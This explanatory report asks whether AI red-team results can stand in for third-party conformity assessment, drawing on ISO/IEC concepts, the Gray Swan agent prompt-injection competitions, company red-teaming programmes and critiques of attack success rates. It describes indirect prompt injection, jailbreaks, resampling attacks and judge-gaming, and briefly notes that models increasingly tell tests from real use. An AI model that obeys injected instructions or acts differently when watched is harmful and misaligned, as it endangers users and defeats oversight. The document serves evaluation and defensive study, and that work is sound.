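# Can security red-team results substitute for third-party conformity assessment of AI systems?

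## What red teaming and conformity assessment are, and what substitution would mean

Red teaming is structured adversarial testing in which people or programs play the attacker and try to make a system fail or break its rules. Conformity assessment is the demonstration that a product, process, person or organisation meets stated requirements. Governments and buyers have long relied on it for machinery, medical devices and children's products, and they often want an independent body to do it when the risks are high. Whether red-team results can substitute for that independent assessment of AI systems depends a good deal on what "substitute" means.

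### Red teaming

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the practice to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators began to play the attacker against classified systems. Computer security also uses a narrower exercise, the penetration test, which is an authorised attempt to break a system's security within an agreed scope and time. Few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but less than a year later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise to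 that date.

The term "red teaming" became less precise when it was applied to AI. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". The definition does not specify which flaws to look for, who looks for them or what happens to the findings. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found that practice varied on nearly all of these points. Some companies ran a single round, while others repeatedly returned to the areas that looked worst. One exercise produced a public dataset of 38,961 attacks, but the organisers of three exercises published no specific examples of harmful behaviour.

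The attackers may be hand-picked specialists, crowdworkers, visitors at an event or other language models, and they may work inside or outside the company. *Reality Check* (2025) treats public red teaming, in which ordinary people probe a system under controlled conditions, as a complement to expert work because it covers a wider range of risks. Access also varies. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds usually reached the model through the same kind of interface that software developers use, while experts sometimes got a version without its safety guardrails. Testing that version helps show what the model can do, but it may differ from the product on sale.

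Red teaming can search for failures or measure how often attacks succeed, and this distinction matters most for the question of substitution. In an open-ended search, the team follows its leads, changes tactics when an attack partly works, and counts finding one serious failure as a success. In a measurement exercise, the team fixes the attack goals and the scoring rule, then reports a number, usually an attack success rate (the share of goals or attempts that succeeded). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that automated methods make red teaming harder to distinguish from safety benchmarking, and cites Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can precede quantitative tests. Many exercises do some of each, so a reader of the report needs to know which one produced the headline result, since a search that finds eleven problems provides little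 information about how often the system fails.

### The steps of conformity assessment

The field's shared vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard published by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. It divides conformity assessment into functions, and ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to designing assessment schemes, sets these out in order. A scheme is the set of rules that specifies the object to be assessed, the requirements and the method.

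*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, uses a coffee pot to show why a standard's scope must fit its aim. If the aim is electrical safety, a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is inadequate.

- **Selection** is the planning: which pots to examine, how many, against which standard.
- **Determination** is the gathering of evidence, by testing, inspection, audit or other means. Here somebody plugs the pot in and measures.
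- **Review and attestation** follow. A reviewer asks whether the evidence is suitable and sufficient and whether the assessors kept to the method. Somebody then decides whether the pot meets the requirements and, if so, issues a statement of conformity such as a certificate or a mark.
- **Surveillance** repeats some of the work later, so that the statement stays valid while the factory goes on making pots.

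A red-team exercise belongs under determination because it only produces information about how a system behaves under attack. Carnahan and Phelps write of testing in general, "It does not include an attestation." A laboratory may add to its report that the sample passed, but under the draft guide that remark applies only to the items tested, whereas a statement of conformity can cover the whole object or product line. The reviewer and the decision-maker judge whether the test results support that broader statement, and ISO/IEC call the decision "the defining activity of conformity assessment".

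AI developers use "evaluation" for any serious test of a model, which can cause confusion because the standard for product certifiers defines the word more narrowly. ERA's *Evaluation*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, reproduces the standard's definition, which is the combination of selection and determination. An evaluation in this sense is therefore complete before anyone reviews it or makes a decision.

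The two styles of red teaming resemble different kinds of determination. ISO/IEC define testing as determining characteristics "according to a procedure", which fits a measurement exercise with fixed goals and scoring well enough. An expert who improvises for three weeks is closer to an inspector, because the definition of inspection allows for professional judgement against general requirements. But a red team asked to find anything harmful may have no requirements at all, and then its report provides evidence without a requirement to judge it against.

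### Who assesses, and who vouches for the assessor

ISO/IEC classify assessment activities by who performs them. The first party is the provider, the organisation that supplies the object being assessed. A second party has a user's interest in the object, as a purchaser does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

An outside firm's work still counts as first-party if the firm acts on the provider's behalf and under its control. The standard's example is a consultant who performs internal audits. An AI company that hires an external red team, chooses the targets and decides what the team may report has therefore not obtained third-party evidence. The deciding factor is control rather than payment, since certification bodies also have paying clients. Testing by a government body is not automatically third-party either, because ISO/IEC list regulators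 who protect consumers among their examples of second parties.

An attestation of conformity is called a declaration when the provider issues it and a certification when a third party does. Carnahan and Phelps say that declarations generally suit cases where nonconformity would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products afterwards.

An independent assessor may still lack skill, so accreditation bodies examine assessors and attest that they are competent, impartial and consistent in a particular task. Different standards apply to different kinds of assessor, which are easy to confuse because one company may hold several roles.

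| Assessor | Standard | What it does | What it issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Measures characteristics of samples by a test method | Test report |
| Inspection body | ISO/IEC 17020 | Examines a product, design or installation, often with professional judgement | Inspection report |
| Product certification body | ISO/IEC 17065 | Evaluates and reviews the evidence, then decides | Certificate |

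Accreditation as a testing laboratory would show that a red-team firm can produce valid results for the tests in its scope, but it would not qualify the firm to certify products. The US workplace-safety agency OSHA asks the private bodies it recognises to comply with both the laboratory standard and the certification standard, which suggests that the two competences are separate. For AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, identifies the certification standard, ISO/IEC 17065, as the preferred one for third-party assessment.

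### Three claims under one word

"Red-team results can substitute for third-party conformity assessment" can mean at least three things, and they differ enormously in ambition.

The strongest form of substitution is full replacement, in which a regulator or buyer accepts the red-team report and asks for no other assessment. The report would then have to cover selection, review, decision and surveillance in addition to its usual function. The ISO/IEC draft makes this hard to justify, because it states that a method for one activity is not by itself a methodology for demonstrating that requirements are met. A defender of full replacement would have to specify who makes the decision and against what requirements, and the proposal would then start to resemble a conformity assessment that includes red teaming.

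Replacing evidence is a far more modest proposal. The assessor still carries out an assessment but accepts existing red-team results instead of running or ordering its own test. Such results often exist before an assessment begins, or come from bodies outside it, and the ISO/IEC draft advises each scheme to specify whether, and on what conditions, assessors may use them. The argument is then about those conditions: which version of the system the team attacked, what method it used, and who controlled the testing.

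A red-team result can also serve as a stopgap where no assessment exists or the law does not yet require one. It should then be compared with having no evaluation at all. Such gaps can last for years: the EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but after amendments in 2026 it will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

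The three should be kept apart because people tend to cite support for one as support for another. For example, a red-team report is better than no information, which is a good reason to ask for one but does not justify cancelling an audit.

### The opening arguments

The first argument for substitution is that red teams find out what a system does when somebody attacks it. An auditor can confirm that a company has a security policy, trained staff and a risk register without learning that. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, describes the aim as going beyond model-level benchmarks by emulating real attacks on complete systems. Formal standards are also slow to arrive. ISO/IEC published a general specification for testing AI systems, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), in November 2025, but the companion part on red teaming,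 ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* Part 7, was a newly registered project in April 2025 and still at that early stage in March 2026. Advocates add that qualified assessors are few. This is plausible, but the number is hard to establish, since in late 2024 CEN-CENELEC still found it unclear whether bodies designated under existing product laws would need a separate designation for AI. Third-party assessment of AI security is also still unproven. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists as open research questions whether assessors reach consistent results and whether organisations with good scores suffer fewer incidents.

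Some proposals try to give red teaming the structure it lacks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) argues that a company can turn its tests into "certification-grade evidence" by running them inside an ISO/IEC 42001 management system, with internal audits and corrective action. This would make the evidence more orderly, but a management-system certificate concerns how an organisation is run, and a well-run organisation can still produce a badly behaved product. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which deals with groups of interacting AI agents, comes closer to setting a pass mark. It would certify a deployment's rules only if failure rates stay below stated limits, and would repeat the procedure after any change to the model, prompt, resources or rules. This is a serious answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it works by adding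 requirements, a decision and surveillance, which suggests that a red-team report alone lacks them.

The case against substitution is that a search for failures has no fixed requirements, no pass mark and no duty to cover everything. An audit, in the ISO/IEC sense, needs its requirements before it starts. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier work by Wood and Duggan warning that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people may share less about weaknesses if they mistake it for one. In the cases Feffer and colleagues describe, crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to subjects where harmful output was easy to get, so harder risks could go entirely untested. More time helps but cannot make the search complete. CEN-CENELEC report that European assessors of medical software used to insist on examining the manufacturer's whole quality system because nobody can test software exhaustively,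 so somebody has to look at how the company develops and monitors it. AI adds another difficulty. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, find that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, which means that dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies how much a clean red-team result proves. If a system produces harmful output with probability *p* on each independent prompt, it survives *n* prompts without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public set, this probability is 5% when *p* ≈ 0.57%. A tester who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about one in 174. That is real assurance about common failures, more than critics of red teaming usually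 grant, but it is weak assurance about rare ones. A system that fails once in a thousand prompts would still pass all 520 about 59% of the time. Reducing that chance below 5% takes nearly 3,000 prompts, or nearly 30,000 if the system fails once in ten thousand. The bound also doesn't apply to prompts unlike those in the test unless someone can justify extending it to them.

Kaur counts an entire expert campaign as one trial, even if it contains hundreds of prompts, because each probe depends on the last. The campaign's value depends on how well it separates dangerous systems from acceptable ones. Suppose a team would break a dangerous system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails to break a system, the odds that the system is dangerous fall by a factor of nine (0.9 divided by 0.1). If the team would instead break an acceptable system 85% of the time, the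 same failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. An assessor would want both rates before giving a clean report any weight, but Kaur notes that laboratories almost never publish how often their procedure succeeds against a model already known to be dangerous.

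## How a red-team exercise is run and scored: the Gray Swan agent competitions

How much a red-team result proves depends on how the testers got it, but few organisers describe their methods well enough for outsiders to check. Two public competitions are exceptions. Both tested AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email, a code editor or a web browser. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran them on its online platform with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

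*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a spring 2025 challenge in which contestants tried to make agents break a wide range of rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a later competition on indirect prompt injection alone. In this kind of attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will obey them.

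| | Spring 2025 challenge | Injection competition |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One month, in four weekly waves | Three weeks, in a pilot and two main waves |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, of which 37 count in the results |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |

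### Choosing the targets

Both competitions began with a list of things the agents must not do. For the spring challenge, the organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, a harmful goal and criteria for success. In one, the agent is a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and the contestant has to obtain somebody else's record. Others involve overpriced insulin, deleted calendars and an inflated score for a job applicant. The contestants therefore worked to fixed requirements, but the organisers chose them, and a bank would learn very little from a scenario about insulin prices.

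Gray Swan designed the injection competition's scenarios with UK AISI and several AI companies. In 18 scenarios the agent uses tools such as a shopping service, in 15 it writes code, and in 8 it operates a computer through screenshots. Each scenario specifies the user's innocent request, where the attacker may insert text, and the harmful action the attacker must get the agent to take. In most scenarios, the attack also fails if the agent's final reply reveals it. The organisers added this condition because users tend to see only the final reply.

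Contestants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That is reasonable given what the contestants knew, but doubtful in other respects. They had three weeks and modest prizes, and a more skilled or more patient attacker might do better while knowing less.

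### Contestants, time and money

Contestants did not know which model they were attacking. In the injection competition, the platform gave each model a random name that differed for each participant and listed the models alphabetically by those names, so the default choice was effectively random too. This kept people from concentrating on a famous model or avoiding one they liked. Most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, but the number of attempts still varied. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 received 12,000 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600.

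To make the models easier to compare, the organisers switched off extended reasoning in all but three and asked vendors to turn off any filters they normally place around a model. These changes also made the models less like the products people use. OpenAI's o3 joined the spring challenge late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it, presumably because contestants had already had weeks of practice.

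The spring competition awarded prizes for the total number of successful attacks, for speed, and for being the first to break a model. Its prize pool works out to less than $3 per successful attack, and the injection competition's pool to less than $5. Apart from the first-break prizes, these rewards give contestants little reason to spend a month on one difficult scenario, as a thief might if the payoff were large.

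Of the 464 contestants in the injection competition, about 50 accounted for 88% of the activity, averaging nearly 4,800 chats each against about 80 for everyone else. One contestant supplied 63 near-identical attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The results would have been somewhat different without that person, and a different 50 enthusiasts might have found other weaknesses.

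### Deciding whether an attack worked

In the spring challenge, programs scored whatever could be checked automatically, such as whether the agent had looked up the wrong patient. Judgements that depended on meaning went to a majority vote of three language models. Contestants whose attacks failed could appeal, first to a stronger model and then to human judges at UK AISI.

Zou and colleagues later found that some attacks had been wrongly scored as successes. One agent had been told not to speak French, and a contestant satisfied the judge by having it repeat a single French loanword a hundred times. In the insulin scenario, an attack was supposed to count only if the agent knowingly overcharged, but the judges also accepted attacks in which some contestants had persuaded it that the price was fair. Contestants appeal only when they have lost, so appeals can add successes but never remove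 false ones. Before building a benchmark from the attacks, the organisers checked them with a stricter judge.

The injection competition mostly used two judges in sequence. A program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model then scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. The organisers set the pass threshold at 7 based on experience in earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. The second judge makes a large difference to the results. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the first judge about 16% of the time, and about 53% of those also passed the second, giving the published success rate of 8.5%. The 16% figure may matter more to a customer whose files were leaked, because it counts harmful actions regardless of how the agent's reply scored.

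### What the percentages are percentages of

Dziemian and colleagues distinguish chats from submissions. A chat is a single attempt, in which the contestant inserts some text and watches what the agent does. If the result looks promising, the contestant can submit it for judging. Excluding duplicates, there were 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions (about a quarter of chats) and 8,648 successes (about 13% of submissions and 3% of chats).

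The published success rates use chats as the denominator, which measures how often an attempt works better than submissions would, since the submission rate depends partly on how well contestants recognise their own successes. But the chat rate falls when beginners make many clumsy attempts, and it counts every unsubmitted chat as a failure. The organisers removed duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints of attacks on the same model and scenario. This catches only exact copies, so an attack with one altered word counts as new.

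For the spring challenge, Zou and colleagues instead divided successes by user sessions and reported an average of 12.7%. Comparing this with the later competition's 3.2%, which is a per-attempt rate, would wrongly suggest that agents had become four times as safe. The spring challenge's per-attempt rate was 3.4%, but we can infer little from that similarity because the tasks differed. The spring challenge included both direct attacks, which succeeded in only 5.7% of sessions, and indirect injections, which succeeded in 27.1%. The later competition used only indirect injections and usually required concealment as well.

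The rates may also be less precise than stated. For scenarios with tools, Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is so narrow that they appear to have treated every chat as an independent trial, although 50 people produced most of the chats and contestants learned from one attempt to the next.

### How the models ranked and how far attacks travelled

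The ranking of the models is more credible than the absolute rates. In the injection competition, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Anthropic's two smaller models had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. OpenAI's models also did well. Kimi K2 had a rate of 4.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. General ability was a poor guide to resistance, since the correlation between attack success and scores on a hard science test was weak and not statistically significant.

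Failure rates are much higher when counted by scenario instead of by attempt. Contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. In the spring challenge, all 22 models failed on every target behaviour. A vendor could therefore truthfully report the best result of the injection competition as a failure rate of half a percent, even though attackers succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. Successes on every model kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants were not running out of ideas.

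To see how well attacks carry over between models, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful ones on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. Zou and colleagues found the same asymmetry in the spring challenge, and also that models from the same company tend to share weaknesses. An assessor could use a stock of attacks that succeeded against the most resistant models as a demanding first test for any new model, and one that takes little effort to run.

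The replays also showed that a single result can be unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the competition by a wide margin, but in the replays fewer attacks succeeded against it (45%) than against Qwen3 VL (53%) or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). Many attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model they had originally worked against. The competition ran each attack only once per model, so luck played some part in the recorded successes, and presumably in the failures too.

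### What outsiders can see

Gray Swan has published the injection competition's test environment but very few of the attacks. The 95 public attacks worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models. Each participating company receives the attacks on its own models and on the open ones, while UK AISI and its US counterpart receive all of them. Restricting access is sensible because many of the attacks may still work, but outside assessors therefore cannot rerun them to check the headline figures.

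Some companies helped to organise the competition that tested their own models. Anthropic proposed the injection competition and made suggestions about its design, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. Anthropic's models came first. Contestants are unlikely to have favoured them, because the models had random names, and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first again in the replays. Still, an assessor applying the ISO/IEC definition of a third party would want to know how much the providers influenced the choice of scenarios.

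### The red teaming that companies commission

Most red teaming of commercial products is run differently. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a programme that began with the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. OpenAI's staff usually decide initially which risks matter, and the company then recruits outside experts to match. It prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias for DALL-E 3.

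OpenAI also decides which version the experts may attack, with or without safeguards. Only the released product has all the protections, including misuse detection and policy enforcement, and by then the public is already using it. The instructions range from open exploration to a fixed list of threats. The experts record each prompt and output, the type of problem, a risk level and their reasons for choosing that level.

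OpenAI's staff score the findings after testing by working out which ones violate an existing policy. Where no policy applies, they consider writing one or changing the behaviour they want from the model, so a requirement can be written after the finding it covers. This is a good way to discover new harms. For example, testers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, and OpenAI then built safeguards and tests for that. But certification needs the requirements to be set before testing.

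Ahmad and colleagues list independent assessment as a benefit of their programme because, they argue, outside experts reduce conflicts of interest. But OpenAI chooses the experts, the version they test and much of the scope. Under the ISO/IEC test of control, that points towards first-party evidence, even though the experts may well be independent-minded. Ahmad and colleagues also write that red teaming needs to be combined with externally set thresholds and accountability for the risks it uncovers.

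Microsoft relies on an internal red team, founded in 2018, which had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes how the team starts from the damage a product could do and works backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. This approach finds weaknesses that a competition about models would never reach. In one video-processing product, an attacker could use a malicious file to exploit an outdated software component, unrelated to the AI model, and reach internal systems.

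Microsoft's team also tests for harm to ordinary users without malicious intent, and it is more cautious than Gray Swan about automated judges. It finds that language models can recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content well enough, but it uses human specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. When testing an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times to allow for chance. These methods are more useful to a company that wants to repair its products than to somebody who wants to compare them, and the team lists a standard way of communicating methods and findings among the field's open questions.

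### Whether reporting has improved

Feffer and colleagues surveyed six exercises in 2024 and found other gaps besides secrecy about the attacks. None of the organisers gave the full cost. They often left out how they had fixed the problems, so a reader could not tell whether the fixes were adequate. All six exercises turned up risky behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues listed questions that every report should answer, including which version the team attacked, what resources it had, what level of risk was acceptable and why any details were missing. They also wanted organisers to name the important risks they had knowingly left untested.

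The papers on the two competitions answer many of these questions. They report the size of the prize pool, the number of attempts and the judging rules, and they openly describe the errors. But both competitions were research projects meant partly for publication, so commissioned work is a harder test of whether such details are disclosed.

A recent example is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by Reflection, which develops open-weight models that anyone can download. Reflection commissioned Gray Swan to attack its Beam model with an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts per scenario. The company reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did, and it explains the difference. In biology and chemistry, the attacker succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios. In the other areas, including cybersecurity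 and prompt injection, single attempts rarely worked, but repeated attempts succeeded in most scenarios. Reflection adds that Gray Swan had trained the injection attacker against Claude models, so readers should be careful when comparing Beam with other models. This level of detail is much better than a bare assurance that experts have tested the model.

Reflection gives far less detail about the human red teaming than about the automated testing. It states that it carried out 1,000 hours of red teaming with one outside firm and 500 with another, and it lists 13 kinds of harm, but it gives no number of failures and no examples. Some of those hours were spent on earlier variants of the model, and Reflection then used the failures in training. The account of the automated testing is also unclear in places. Reflection gives the number of biological scenarios as 50, but its own breakdown by subject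 adds up to 150, perhaps because Gray Swan drew the 50 from a larger set. The chapter is titled "Predeployment Third Party Assurance Evaluations", yet it includes the company's internal red teaming. In this case, reporting has improved for automated attacks and scoring, but readers still have to work out who tested what.

### What a buyer could learn about one product

Suppose a hospital is considering an assistant that reads staff email and runs on Claude Opus 4.5, and the seller offers the injection competition as evidence. The hospital could conclude that attackers can sometimes take over this model without the user noticing, because contestants did so in 13 scenarios. It could also conclude that the model resisted this group of attackers better than its rivals did at the time. The second conclusion goes out of date quickly, since Gray Swan held further rounds until at least August 2026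 and several of the rival models had successors by November.

The hospital could not conclude that its own assistant would fail once in 200 attacks. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their absolute rates as a measure of security in real use. The competition tested the model without extended reasoning and without the vendor's filters, in scenarios that may not resemble a hospital's email. What the seller builds around a model can greatly affect its security. In its own test with one fixed type of injection, Reflection cut the success rate against Beam from 3.1% to 0.3% by adding a short policy to the agent's instructions. With the same policy, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, failed 5.2% of the time. A seller's additions can also make the assistant less secure, for instance by giving it access to patient records, which no scenario included.

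The hospital also could not treat the 24 unbroken scenarios as safe. The 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 average about 325 per scenario. By Kaur's arithmetic for clean results, 325 failed attempts would still be compatible with a success rate of nearly 1%, even on the generous assumption that the attempts were independent.

The competition also had no pass mark, and nobody in it was responsible for setting one. A rate of half a percent may be tolerable for an assistant that drafts newsletters but unacceptable for one that can forward medical records. The hospital would have to set its own limit and then ask for a test of the assistant as sold. Gray Swan offers to run its full set of attacks on request, so the seller could at least supply those results.

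## When attack success rates can be compared: the Microsoft Research analysis

If a second seller offers the hospital a rival assistant, the hospital will want to compare the two red-team reports, which might give attack success rates of 2% and 8%. The assistant with the lower rate may be safer, or its testers may have made fewer attempts, chosen milder goals or used a stricter judge. An assessor deciding whether to accept a seller's red-team result instead of running a new test has the same problem, because the seller's number is useful only if it measures what the assessor's own test would measure.

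Alexandra Chouldechova, A. Feder Cooper and four colleagues at Microsoft argue that attack success rates often fail to support the claim that one system is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger. Their January 2026 paper, *Comparison requires valid measurement*, is from the position track of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Its examples come from academic work on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse.

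### What the percentage estimates

The paper starts from a hypothetical drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors use these figures to estimate survival among future patients. Comparing two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the standard one would be invalid, however many patients took part, because the two figures estimate different things. Chouldechova and colleagues find that red-teaming studies commonly make this kind of comparison.

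An attack success rate is also an estimate. It estimates the probability that an attack succeeds, and that probability has no definite value until somebody specifies a threat model, which in this paper has three parts:

- The *success criteria* are a rule that takes a request and the system's response and returns 1 if the response is undesirable and 0 if it isn't. They represent the ideal verdict, such as an expert's ruling on whether the response violates a company's policy.
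- The *goal distribution* is the population of harmful requests that matter, with the frequency of each.
- The *conditions* are the attackers' constraints, resources and information.

Testers use a judge to approximate the success criteria and a finite list of requests to represent the goal distribution, because they cannot judge thousands of responses perfectly or send every possible harmful request. Either the judge or the list can be a poor match for what it represents.

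Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which rules out comparing two-year survival with three-year survival. *Measurement validity* requires that each reported rate accurately measures its own probability. A larger sample reduces random error, but it cannot make the comparison meaningful if either condition fails. Even a perfect measurement is uninformative if undesirable behaviour is badly defined. A tester who defined it as any response containing the word "hibiscus" could measure it perfectly and learn nothing about safety.

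### One try against many

In jailbreaking research, the attack success rate is usually the share of goals that attackers achieved, where a goal is one harmful request. Testers who allow several tries per goal often count the goal as achieved if any of the tries works. If every try has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which rises quickly:

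| Chance per try | 1 try | 50 tries | 100 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 39% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 92% | 99% | Almost 100% |

The last column comes from a comparison published in 2023 by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. Against Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). They concluded that their method was more effective, but they had collected 392 responses per goal for it and scored the most promising one, while GCG got a single response per goal. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would score 98% with 392 tries and 1% with one. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but comparing these two rates doesn't show that it is.

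Huang and colleagues had also varied the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words, and concluded that some of them made the model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 responses per goal under each setting. The single-try success rate stayed at about 20% under all but the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose with randomness. Most of the apparent effect therefore came from counting the best of many tries.

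The single-try rate can stay the same while the best-of-many rate rises, because an average hides differences between goals. If 20 of 100 goals always succeed and 80 never do, the success rate is 20% whether each goal gets one try or 49. If every goal instead succeeds on a fifth of tries, the single-try rate is still 20%, but nearly all the goals succeed at least once in 49 tries. A reader therefore cannot convert one rate into the other by putting the average into the formula.

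The same thing happens with agents. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes government testers' attacks on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with five kinds of harmful task. The average success rate rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance on each try, at least one of 25 tries would almost always have succeeded, so some attacks must have had very little chance however often the testers repeated them. A buyer can't learn from either average which tasks those were, and this matters because sending a harmless email to a stranger is far less serious than leaking a drive full of files.

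Repeating an unmodified request can succeed about as often as a deliberate attack. Junjie Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries per goal, but their baseline gave each unmodified request only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but anyone who promotes an attack that takes 50 tries should first show that it succeeds more often than sending the unmodified request 50 times.

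The 83% comes from a very high randomness setting that few products would use. The effect is smaller at ordinary settings but still large. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) repeated unmodified requests at the default setting of Ollama, a common program for running open models. None of their 50 requests succeeded against Llama 2 7B on a single try. After 100 tries each, half had succeeded according to the strictest of their three judges, or about 42% according to an informal reading by hand.

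Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many responses each could use per goal. Against the open model Vicuna, an attack called rewriting scored 64% with up to 25 responses, and DeepInception scored 32% with one. When each could use up to five, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The size of the change is uncertain because they also cut the number of starting points for rewriting and did not repeat the runs. Still, an assessor would have chosen a different attack as the tougher test depending on which result they used.

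Inconsistent terminology makes these problems harder to notice. Researchers use "Top-1" both for a goal that at least one of many attacks achieved and for the single attack that did best across all goals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a clearer notation, with ASR@1 for one attempt and ASR@N for *N* attempts. But this notation doesn't specify whether the percentage refers to goals, attempts or sessions. That difference already makes the two Gray Swan competitions look more different than they are.

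### Requests that break no rule

The list of goals can also be invalid. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to cover 16 kinds of behaviour that large AI companies prohibit, with ten for each. Before any attack, 31% to 52% of the requests succeeded, depending on the model, and in some categories the figure reached 80% or more. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, which is a simpler explanation for these rates than very unsafe models. Under adult content, for example, one request was for an explanation of how subscriptions to adult websites work, and answering it would not violate any reasonable reading of the companies' policies.

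They then checked all ten requests on political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would have been a clear violation for only one request, borderline for seven and clearly not a violation for two. Several requests asked only whether the model *could* write campaign material, so an answer such as "yes, tell me more" would not yet be a violation. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as a failure to enforce an explicit prohibition.

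The same flaw affects the 83% success rate that Chouldechova and colleagues obtained by resampling, because they used the same 160 requests. Some of those successes must be answers to harmless questions, so 83% is not a reliable measure of how often Llama 2 produces harmful material. Their point about repetition still holds, because the 17 jailbreak methods also benefited from the easy requests.

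Comparing attack success rates between risk areas requires particular care because nobody calibrates the difficulty of the requests used in each area. A model may appear to resist requests about crime better than requests about hate speech only because the crime requests were easier to resist. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests were samples of what real users ask, because the rates would then show how often each problem occurs in practice.

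### How errors by the judge distort a comparison

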